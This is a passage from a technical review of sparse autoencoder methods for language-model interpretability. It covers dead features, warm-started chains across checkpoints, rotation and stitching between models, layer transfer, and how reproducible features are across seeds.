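If 40% of features are dead and keep their starting directions (a cosine of 1), and the rest have a cosine of 0.7, the mean cosine is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to a turn of 35 degrees, but the live features have turned by about 46 degrees and the dead ones have not turned.

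The error is worse when the number of dead features grows along a chain. Here the living features turn by the same amount at every step:

| Dead features | Average cosine, living features | Average cosine, whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The dictionary is collapsing, but a plot of the last column alone would make the model look as if it were stabilizing. Features that fire very rarely cause a milder version of this problem, because they get few updates and tend to stay close to their old directions. A count of dead features does not include them, but comparing features with similar firing rates would reduce the bias.

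### What the 95% share means

For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the release gives a "raw share" of 95.1%, which falls to 91.3% after "dividing out frozen latents", meaning dead features. Its description doesn't define the share. However, it notes that both figures can be recomputed from a log of each step's decoder cosine and dead fraction, which suggests a ratio of the rotation in the null arm to the rotation in the real arm:

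$$\text{share} = \frac{1 - \bar{c}_{\text{null}}}{1 - \bar{c}_{\text{real}}}$$

On this reading, retraining on the unchanged model produced about 95% as much measured rotation as retraining on the fine-tuned checkpoints. The adjustment also makes sense, because the formula for $\bar{c}$ gives a measured rotation of $1 - \bar{c} = (1 - f)(1 - c)$, and dividing this by the living fraction $1 - f$ gives $1 - c$, the rotation of the living features.

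Dead features cancel out of the share if both arms have the same fraction of them, but otherwise they can distort it badly. Suppose the living features have an average cosine of 0.75 in the null arm and 0.70 in the real arm, which gives a share of 0.25/0.30, or 83%. If 10% of features are dead in the null arm and 40% in the real arm, the measured rotations are 0.225 and 0.18. The raw share is then 125%, as if retraining alone moved the dictionary more than retraining and fine-tuning together.

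At layer 18, the adjustment was small and multiplied the share by 0.96. If the inferred formula is right, the fraction of features still alive was about 4% smaller in the real arm than in the null arm, for example 86.4% against 90%. Fine-tuning would then have left a few more features dead than retraining alone, but far too few to count as a collapse.

The model's influence could also be larger than it seems from an adjusted share of 91.3%. For two vectors of length 1, $1 - \cos$ is half the squared distance between them. If fine-tuning and retraining move a column in directions at right angles, their squared distances add, and the remaining 8.7% corresponds to a movement $\sqrt{0.087} \approx 0.29$ times as long as the total movement.

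A change in the model should push all seeds in the same direction, whereas random variation from retraining differs between seeds, so comparing the directions of movement could reveal such a change. The release stores layer-18 decoders from four real and four null chains for a pairwise direction test. The null chains are useful here too, since an SAE that hasn't finished training may move in a consistent direction even when the model stays fixed.

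Finding the individual features that moved with the model is harder. A researcher could compare each feature's rotation in the real chain with its rotation in 12 null runs. If fine-tuning had no effect, the real rotation would still be the largest of the 13 for about one feature in 13. In a dictionary of 7,168 features, the size used at layer 18, that means about 550 false positives.

The share due to retraining could be quite different in another experiment. The team varied the seeds of the SAEs but not of the fine-tuning, and every real chain uses the same sequence of checkpoints. A second fine-tuning run might change the model more or less. The paper also draws no conclusions from layer 23, where the mean dominates the activations and none of the team's SAEs reconstructed them acceptably. Simon and colleagues found that a large mean leaves many features dead, so the layers that are hardest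 to warm-start may also be the hardest to calibrate. The team excluded an earlier set of SAEs that used a different activation rule, BatchTopK, because their threshold had received no gradient.

Retraining's share of the measured change should fall as checkpoints get further apart, because the model contributes more rotation while the null step contributes the same amount. The share is therefore probably lower between early pretraining checkpoints than in a short fine-tuning run. No published SAE chain through pretraining appears to include a null step.

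Fine-tuning can change when a feature fires without turning its decoder column, so a high share doesn't show that fine-tuning left the features unchanged either. Chopra kept the SAE frozen and found that fine-tuning on 2,000 GSM8K examples lowered the average cosine between the old and new SAE codes at layer 22 to 0.708. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also compared checkpoints through a fixed dictionary and found a more concentrated change, with only about ten features changing substantially in average activation after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

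### Why directions move when the model does not

If the base SAE had already reached a single best dictionary, more training on the same activations would leave it roughly where it was. A low reconstruction error does not guarantee this, because different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well. Gupte and colleagues show why with their linear autoencoder. Let the columns of $W$ be its decoder directions, at right angles to each other, and let $Q$ be any rotation within the space they span. The rotated decoder $W' = WQ$ gives the same reconstruction, because

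$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

For example, if two columns lie along the axes of a plane, rotating both by 45 degrees leaves every reconstruction unchanged. But each column then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its old direction, and a concept that one feature represented is spread over both. An SAE has less freedom to rotate its columns because it must reconstruct each input from a few non-negative activations, which makes some sets of directions better than others. But training may take a long time to find the better ones.

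Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured how long SAEs trained from different seeds take to develop similar decoders. Liu trained the SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, then matched each decoder column with the most similar column in another SAE and averaged the cosine similarities. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but for TopK SAEs, agreement between decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73.

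The chance level for this measure is well above zero, because the measure takes each column's best match from a whole dictionary. Liu's transformer has a width of 128. Among 1,000 random directions in 128 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.28 with it. Liu calculates the chance level for each case, and the final agreement of 0.73 is 2.44 times that level. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, SAEs of every size tested reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance with enough training.

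*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance, given limited compute and a stored set of activations. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in when features fired and what they did lagged behind.

Agreement between two decoders can rise only if their columns move. If SAE training stops when the reconstruction loss levels off, the columns may therefore still have far to rotate, and retraining at the next checkpoint will keep turning them even if the model is the same. Liu compared separate seeds, not successive SAEs in a chain, so this explanation of the null step is an inference. It can be tested by training the base SAE for much longer before starting the chain, which should reduce the rotation in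 the null step. Unfinished SAE training could also contribute to the late decoder movement that Xu and colleagues saw after features had formed.

Repairing dead features can also distort similarity. When Liu reset dead features during training, agreement between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resets. Liu calls the jump a "phantom consistency artifact". A null step should therefore treat dead features the same way as the real chain, or the difference between them will partly reflect the repair method.

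### High scores from directions that barely moved

Retraining can rotate decoder columns even when the model hasn't changed. A dictionary can also reconstruct a new checkpoint well even if its columns have hardly moved towards the new features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an SAE's performance depends on learning decoder directions. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the "frozen decoder" version, the columns kept their random starting directions. In the "soft-frozen" version, the columns could move, but after each step they pulled back any column whose cosine with its starting direction had fallen below a set limit.

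These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Decoder | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Cosine with start at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Cosine with start at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Cosine with start at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |

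A probing score of 0.5 is chance level. The causal editing test swaps feature values between two inputs, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language is spoken in Paris. With a limit of 0.80, the SAE lost about 7 points of explained variance and 6 points on probing, but did as well as the fully trained SAE on editing. Its features were also nearly as easy to describe. A language model using short written descriptions of the features predicted when they would fire with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE.

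Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a column confined to such a narrow range has almost no chance of reaching any particular concept's direction. That is true for an exact match, but a column can turn 37 degrees and still have a cosine of 0.80 with its starting direction. A column that starts at right angles to a concept can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, so the soft-frozen decoder is far from random. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter test, and it does much worse on reconstruction and editing.

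Training the decoder helps. The fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 of the team's comparisons, and they scored significantly higher on single-feature probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) likewise found that trained SAEs reconstructed image-model activations better than SAEs with random decoders in every setting, while using fewer active features. The random-decoder SAEs left 11% to 19% of the variance unexplained even with 389 to 1,177 active features.

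The early part of training matters most for a warm start. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder columns were still close to their random starting directions. That 5% is 25 million tokens, more than SAE-Track uses to train any SAE after the first. An inherited dictionary starts out much better than a random one, so its columns may need to move even less to reach a high explained variance. To measure how much updating the decoder contributes, a researcher could retrain a second copy of the SAE at each checkpoint with the inherited decoder columns frozen and everything else free to learn. If both copies reach the same explained variance, that score is not evidence that the columns adapted to changes in the model.

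A low number of dead features would also not show how much of the measured change comes from retraining. Korznikov and colleagues found that only 0.5% of features were dead with a frozen decoder and 0.1% with full training, counting a feature as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a million.

Explained variance is especially uninformative about rare features. One experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the directions those three recovered were among the most common.

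## Transfer across larger gaps: layers, model sizes and separate training runs

Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's coordinate system in place, so an SAE trained on the base model often works on the fine-tuned one with little or no retraining. Models trained separately don't share a coordinate system. Both may learn to recognise legal contracts, but they need not represent that concept in the same direction, so the encoder row that detects it in one model can point in an unrelated direction in the other. If this mismatch is the main problem, researchers can correct much of it by converting the SAE's weights to the new model's coordinates before retraining.

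### One SAE, several training seeds

Jordan McCann tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on two groups of models. Within each group, the models had the same architecture but different random seeds. One group consisted of toy transformers that learned to check nested brackets, with 104,000 parameters and 64-dimensional activations. The other consisted of nine public versions of Pythia-70M, with 512-dimensional activations. McCann trained ReLU SAEs on one model from each group and applied them, frozen, to the others in that group.

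Transfer failed almost everywhere inside the models. The lowest average explained variance, −6.56, came from a toy SAE with 32 features per dimension. In Pythia, the averages at seven positions ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and were negative in all the deeper layers. Transfer was perfect only at the input of toy models that shared their input weights, where the activations were identical.

McCann also gave the toy SAEs Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. SAEs with 8 features per dimension reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. These SAEs can therefore reconstruct inputs unlike their training data as long as the variance lies along the same directions, which suggests that changed directions caused the failure. But the noise contained no concepts, so a high explained variance does not show that an SAE has detected concepts.

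### Fitting the rotation

Run the same text through both models. Let $x_i$ be the activation of token $i$ in the model that the SAE trained on, $x'_i$ its activation in the other model, and $\mu$ and $\mu'$ the two means. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation $R$ (possibly including a reflection) that brings the two sets of centred activations closest together:

$$R = \underset{R^\top R = I}{\arg\min} \sum_i \lVert (x'_i - \mu') - R\,(x_i - \mu) \rVert^2$$

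No iterative training is necessary. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to align a model's activations across languages, gives the solution through a singular value decomposition:

$$M = \sum_i (x'_i - \mu')(x_i - \mu)^\top = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = U V^\top$$

Suppose four tokens have old activations $(\pm 2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1)$, and the new model turns all of them by 90 degrees anticlockwise. Then

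$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values, 8 and 2, reflect how much variance lies along each direction. Procrustes discards them and keeps only the rotation. If the two tokens at $(0, \pm 1)$ were missing, the second singular value would be zero, and a rotation and a reflection would fit equally well, because Procrustes cannot determine $R$ in directions where the activations don't vary.

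*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) says the method requires equal dimensions, a linear relation between the two spaces, and known pairs of examples. Two checkpoints of one model meet the first requirement, and they meet the third because running any text through both gives a pair of activations for every token. The method also needs little data. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, and McCann's sample of 65,536 Pythia tokens provides about 256 values per parameter.

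To use the old SAE, McCann rotated the new model's activations into the old coordinates first:

| Models | Explained variance before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared input and output weights | negative at every internal position | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Toy, no shared weights | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70M | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

In the toy models with shared weights, the rotated scores were within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own model. In Pythia, recovery was weakest at the input to the first layer, where the activations vary in very few directions.

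### Good reconstruction, different features

Rotation restores reconstruction much better than it restores the behaviour of individual features. McCann correlated each feature's activations on the original model with its activations on another model for the same tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to 15–51%, depending on the layer.

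The noise test helps explain the difference. Rotation lines up the main directions of variance, and an SAE can reconstruct activations along those directions without firing the same features on the same tokens. A researcher who wants to keep feature labels after a rotation should therefore check both reconstruction and firing correlations.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a rotation. Using a separate SAE for each Pythia model, McCann found that over 99% of decoder columns at intermediate layers had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and that the best matches had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders match across seeds but the encoders do not. But rotating a model's activations should rotate both the encoder rows and the decoder columns. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a column's best match among 4,096 others would typically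 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16.

Even on the same model, SAEs trained with different random seeds share only some of their features. The research group EleutherAI compared two SAEs for one layer of Pythia-160M and found that they shared 53% of their features, counting a pair of features as shared if the cosine similarities between their encoder vectors and between their decoder vectors both exceeded 0.7. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found an overlap of only 30% between SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

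McCann's figures would make sense if all the SAEs started from the same random decoder and their decoder columns barely moved during training. The decoder match would then reflect the shared starting weights and would not be evidence about the models. This is plausible because the SAEs were trained on only about 65,500 distinct tokens, and Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can reconstruct well with columns still near their starting directions. Training each SAE from different random weights would test this explanation.

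### Moving the rotation into the weights

Researchers can build the rotation into the SAE itself, so that it accepts the new model's activations directly. With the encoder and decoder defined as before, the new weights are

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}} R^\top, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = R\,W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = \mu' + R\,(b_{\text{dec}} - \mu)$$

and $b_{\text{enc}}$ stays the same. To see why this works, suppose the drift is exactly a rotation and a mean shift, so that $x' = \mu' + R(x - \mu)$. Then $x' - b'_{\text{dec}} = R(x - b_{\text{dec}})$, and the new pre-activation is

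$$W_{\text{enc}} R^\top R\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

This equals the old pre-activation, so every feature fires exactly as before. The decoder columns keep their length of 1, and each feature keeps its index. If the activations have also grown by a factor $s$, multiplying the encoder biases and any JumpReLU thresholds by $s$ and setting $b'_{\text{dec}} = \mu' + sR(b_{\text{dec}} - \mu)$ corrects for that.

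A warm start can then use these weights. This could prevent some dead features, because features that would have stopped firing after a 75-degree turn instead fire from the first batch and receive gradients. It can't revive features that were already dead at the old checkpoint, since their pre-activations also stay the same.

To track how feature $i$ changes during retraining, a researcher should compare its final decoder column with $R d_i$, its rotated starting direction. Comparing it with $d_i$ would count the shared rotation as a change in every feature.

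McCann did not retrain any of the rotated SAEs, so the benefit of rotation to a warm start is an inference. Measuring it would require warm-starting two SAEs on the same checkpoint, one from the copied weights and one from the rotated weights, and counting the dead features in each.

### Stitching models of different sizes

A square rotation can't connect models whose activations have different dimensions. Chen and colleagues instead fit affine maps, which combine a matrix with an offset and can stretch and shear as well as rotate. They call the pair of maps between two models a stitch. If $x_A$ is an activation in the small model and $x_B$ the matching one in the large model, the maps are

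$$x_A \approx P_\downarrow x_B + c_\downarrow, \qquad x_B \approx P_\uparrow x_A + c_\uparrow$$

Both maps train together on the same text, about 180,000 web documents with up to 512 tokens each. The loss penalises errors in each direction and on round trips, so that mapping an activation up and back down returns roughly the original.

To apply a small model's SAE to the large model, one could map each activation down, run the SAE and map the result back up. All of these steps except the activation rule are affine, so they collapse into a new SAE:

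$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}} P_\downarrow, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = b_{\text{enc}} + W_{\text{enc}} c_\downarrow, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}, \quad b'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow b_{\text{dec}} + c_\uparrow$$

Chen and colleagues' SAEs don't subtract the decoder bias before encoding. The rotation is the special case where $P_\downarrow = R^\top$ and $P_\uparrow = R$.

The stitched SAEs were poor substitutes for trained ones. The SAE for Pythia-70M added 0.36 nats of loss in its own model and 2.16 nats after transfer to Pythia-160M. In the transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the added loss rose from 0.08 to 0.96 nats. In the GPT-2 pair, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for particular subjects tended to transfer either well or badly, a split that an average score would hide.

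A more flexible map does not always help. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned models that were each trained on a single language. Neither affine maps nor a small neural network beat a Procrustes rotation at retrieving matching text. Yet at one layer, the rotation's remaining error was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations, mostly in directions that the target model hardly uses. Retrieval can work despite such errors, but an SAE has to reconstruct the whole vector. For models of unequal width, *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses rectangular Procrustes maps, which preserve lengths and angles when they place the smaller space inside the larger one.

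### What the 50% saving measures

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) state in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, the conference version of the same paper, that starting from a stitched SAE can cut the compute needed for training on the larger model by 50%. To measure this, they trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M from stitched and random weights and counted the floating-point operations each run needed before the moving average of its explained variance passed a given threshold. For thresholds around 0.90, the stitched run needed 30% to 50% fewer operations, including those used to train the stitch.

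The comparison assumes that an SAE for the small model already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full run takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations on Pythia-70M and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ on Pythia-160M, and that the stitch adds about 1% of the Pythia-160M figure. If the 30% to 50% saving held for a whole run, someone who needed both SAEs would save about 18% to 30% of the total compute. Someone who needed only the larger one would use more compute by training the small one first. The estimates also leave out the compute needed to run the language models and collect activations.

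Reaching a threshold sooner is different from ending with a better SAE. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of the form $L = A\,C^{-\beta}$, where $L$ is the reconstruction error and $C$ the compute:

| Larger model | Starting weights | $A$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | random | 41.2 | 0.16 |
| | stitched | 18.5 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 medium | random | 42.3 | 0.15 |
| | stitched | 5.0 | 0.10 |

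A smaller $\beta$ means error falls more slowly as compute increases. In both pairs, the stitched start has the smaller $\beta$, so its relative advantage shrinks with longer training. Chen and colleagues call the fits approximate, and the rounded values are too coarse to show where the curves would cross. An explained-variance threshold also does not account for the extra dead features in the stitched runs.

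For small dictionaries, the stitch took more compute than it saved. This matters less for checkpoints of one model, because a Procrustes rotation takes far less compute than training an SAE. However, the 30% to 50% figure compares stitched weights with random ones. Between checkpoints, researchers can also copy the old weights unchanged, and the experiment does not show how much a change of coordinates would improve on that.

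### Copying an SAE to the next layer

In an earlier study, *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) reused SAEs between neighbouring layers with no change of coordinates. They trained a JumpReLU SAE from scratch on each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, using 1 billion tokens per SAE, then copied each one to a neighbouring layer and trained it further there. The SAE comes from the layer before in forward transfer and from the layer after in backward transfer.

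Plain copying is reasonable here because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so most of the vector carries over in the same coordinates. Without retraining, the copied SAEs worked partially on neighbouring layers, and better on the preceding layer than on the following one. A later layer's SAE may already have features for what earlier layers added, since much of it remains in the later activations, but an earlier layer's SAE cannot have features for information that the model has not yet added.

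After retraining on 100 million tokens, a tenth of the original data, the copied SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as those trained from scratch, and sometimes better. Backward transfer gave better reconstruction than forward transfer. The copied SAEs also scored higher in tests of whether a small set of features could account for the model's behaviour on three language tasks. Human raters judged 32 features from each SAE, and their ratings showed no significant difference in interpretability.

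Ghilardi and colleagues report that forward transfer cut total training steps by 42% and backward transfer by 46%. Savings of this size would be expected if half the layers still need an SAE trained from scratch. For example, if 6 of 12 SAEs train on 1 billion tokens each and the other 6 on 100 million each, the total falls from 12 billion to 6.6 billion, or by 45%. Starting every SAE after the first from the previous one would take only 2.1 billion tokens, but the study tested single transfers between neighbouring layers. It therefore does not show whether errors or dead features would build up along a chain such as SAE-Track's, and its main results include no counts of dead features.

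Many copied features also kept their old meanings. Ghilardi and colleagues compared features with the same index by the tokens that most activated them and the output tokens they promoted or suppressed. They warn that this "feature transfer" could stop an SAE from learning features specific to the new layer. Backward transfer, which gave better reconstruction, produced less overlap than forward transfer at every layer except one. The features of copied and freshly trained SAEs diverged more in deeper layers, and they advise caution with transfers that involve the last layer.

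### Checkpoints are related by more than a rotation

Checkpoints of one run share a history, so one might expect a rotation to work better between them than between separate models. McCann tested two cases, and their results differ:

| Checkpoints | Explained variance before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 |
| Pythia-70M, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | −0.86 | 0.73 |

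The toy SAE needed little correction over the second half of training. In Pythia, rotation removed most of the failure, but the rotated SAE still left 27% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as an SAE tested on the checkpoint it had trained on (score 0.907). It also scored lower than rotated SAEs did between separate Pythia runs, where every average was at least 0.85. The Pythia checkpoint result comes from one layer of one model, and McCann advises readers in the summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, not to take it seriously without further study.

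The size of the fitted rotation is also a poor measure of drift. McCann uses $\lVert R - I \rVert_F$, the square root of the summed squared differences between $R$ and the identity matrix. For the two Pythia checkpoints it is 16.8, compared with 32 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The average cosine between a random direction and its rotated version is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2}{2d} = 1 - \frac{16.8^2}{1024} \approx 0.72$$

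which corresponds to a turn of about 44 degrees. But this average gives every direction equal weight, including those where the activations hardly vary and the fit is arbitrary. At the toy model's input, the distance between checkpoints was 10.4, close to the 11.3 of a random rotation, yet the unrotated SAE still explained at least 90% of the variance. The toy vocabulary has only nine meaningful tokens, so most of the 64 dimensions at the input probably carry no information. The average cosine between the old and new centred activations is a better measure because it counts only directions that the activations use.

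A likely reason for the remaining Pythia error is that a model at step 3,000 has learned much less than it will have by step 143,000, whereas two finished models have learned much the same things. A rotation preserves the variance along each direction it turns, so it cannot map old activations with variances of 4 and 1 along two directions onto new ones with variances of 4 and 4. Li and colleagues saw this kind of change during pretraining, when the number of directions in use grew. Features can also turn by different amounts as the model trains, and a single matrix cannot match all of these changes.

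The inherited dictionary also has no features for concepts that the model learned after the old checkpoint. The rotation maps a new concept's direction into the old coordinates, but no encoder row has learned to detect the concept there. If such concepts account for 15% of the new checkpoint's activation variance and the dictionary misses them entirely, explained variance can't exceed 0.85. Retraining has to build the missing features from existing ones. Dead features are the obvious spare capacity, but they receive no gradient without a repair method.

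## Training afresh at each checkpoint, or once on all of them

A cold start trains a new sparse autoencoder from random weights at each checkpoint, while a crosscoder trains one dictionary on several checkpoints at once. Neither inherits weights, so dead features cannot carry over from an earlier dictionary. However, cold-started dictionaries have no common feature order, and a crosscoder needs a separate encoder and decoder for every checkpoint.

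### One dictionary per checkpoint

Stecher and colleagues provide the main example of cold starts through pretraining. They trained TopK SAEs from scratch at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Each SAE has 64 features per dimension, which gives 49,152 for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Pythia-410M.

Each SAE was trained on about 256,000 activation vectors (4,000 steps with a batch size of 64, at one vector per token). The paper puts the figure at 128,000 tokens when it describes a control run of 1.28 million tokens as ten times larger, but it calculates the control's total as 5,000 steps times a batch size of 256, and the same calculation gives 256,000 here. Even the higher figure is very small. With 32 features active per token, it yields 8.2 million activations, or about 167 for each feature of the smaller dictionary if all fired equally often. Rare features would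 have received only a handful of updates.

The quality of these SAEs is hard to judge. The paper refers readers to an appendix for explained variance, but the appendix gives no values. It does give the loss recovered at the last checkpoint for three layers, measured against replacing the activations with their mean:

| Layer | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, layer 11 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 23 | 0.33 |
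| Pythia-160M, layer 11 | −0.33 |

The mean is a harder baseline to beat than zero, so these values are not comparable with the 95% to 99% that other studies report. They are still low, and the negative one means the SAE's output harmed the model more than a constant vector did.

### A collapse without inherited weights

The SAEs for layer 11 of Pythia-160M lost nearly all their active features late in training. The number of features that fired on at least 0.5% of tokens fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000 and 37 at step 143,000. Because 32 features fire on every token, those 37 must have fired on about 86% of tokens on average.

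The SAE for step 120,000 had 94% fewer active features than the SAE for step 80,000, though both started from random weights. If the later SAE had started from the earlier one's weights, the drop would have looked like dead-feature collapse caused by the transfer. Training on more tokens helped little. In the control with 1.28 million tokens, 38 features were active instead of 37, and the loss recovered rose only to 0.01.

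Stecher and colleagues trace the collapse to changes in the language model. Between steps 80,000 and 143,000, the layer's largest activation values fell from 108 to 15, while the average length of its vectors rose from 62 to 108. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions share the variance, fell from 84 to 13. Low rank alone does not explain the failure, because layer 11 of Pythia-410M reached a rank of 6 and its SAE still worked. The team also cites the loss of the outlier values and a rotation towards the directions the model uses to predict tokens as causes.

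A large constant offset is another possible cause. Simon and colleagues showed that such an offset can make TopK select the same few features on every input, and these SAEs do not subtract a mean before encoding. Stecher and colleagues do not report the size of the offset. Whatever the cause, a sudden loss of features along a warm-started chain is evidence against the inherited weights only if an SAE trained from scratch at the same checkpoint keeps its features.

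### Matching features between dictionaries

Cold-started SAEs order their features arbitrarily, so researchers have to match features after training. Stecher and colleagues ran 20,000 tokens through both checkpoints and correlated each old feature's activations with each new feature's. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This can differ from matching each feature with its nearest neighbour, as in this made-up case:

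| | New feature X | New feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Old feature B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Both old features, A and B, correlate best with X. Pairing A with X at 0.90 leaves B paired with Y at 0.30, for a total of 1.20. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65.

With the team's cutoff of 0.5, the Hungarian pairing keeps both features. Pairing A with X first would keep only one and record a death (B) and a birth (Y) from the same data. The cutoff is fairly lenient, since two features that each fire at constant strength on 100 of the 20,000 tokens reach it if they fire together on about 50.

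A lineage is a chain of accepted matches. The team uses the term "persistent carriers" for long-lived features, meaning lineages that stayed matched at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51 of them, or 43 if the rule requires five checkpoints and 37 if it requires all six. An earlier project on the smaller Pythia-70M also reported that features could be matched between SAEs for different checkpoints.

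The usual alternative is to match features by direction. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and count a feature as shared only if both runs choose the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The cutoff is needed because one-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, however poor the match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives conditions under which the two runs can agree on most partners even though far fewer pairs are closely aligned. Even closely aligned features may affect the model differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* recommends reporting how many pairs also pass a test on the model's output.

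Firing correlations are better than directions for matching features across checkpoints, because a model can rotate a concept's direction between checkpoints and still use it on the same tokens. A correlation cutoff would still match the feature in that case, but a cosine cutoff would count it as having died.

### Seeds disagree

Matching features is difficult even between SAEs trained on one fixed model. Paulo and Belrose found that their large SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42%, although both had trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

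Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and larger $k$, and rose with longer training. Many unmatched features had clear interpretations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the other SAE (similarity 0.10) fired on fragments of words. An SAE can therefore lack an interpretable feature even though the model contains the concept.

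Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using 1 billion tokens for each. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and only the initial weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is far above 30%, but the dictionary was smaller and the test compared only decoder columns.

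The average conceals two groups. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
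| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |

A researcher who plans to match cold-started SAEs could therefore accept lower explained variance to get more reproducible features. Longer training also helps, but the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features matter less to the model than stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to explained variance and the model's predictions.

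Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs span much the same subspace, so they are not simply noise. This subspace has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable features span. The team reproduced this with synthetic activations built from 80 directions spread through 32 dimensions and 20 directions that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE covered the plane with a different set of directions.

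One way to reduce the disagreement is to pool features from several SAEs, remove near-duplicates and initialize a new SAE with the features that reappear most often. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs this way, and after brief training they had nearly normal explained variance and far fewer unstable features. Doing this at every checkpoint would multiply the compute by the number of SAEs in the pool.

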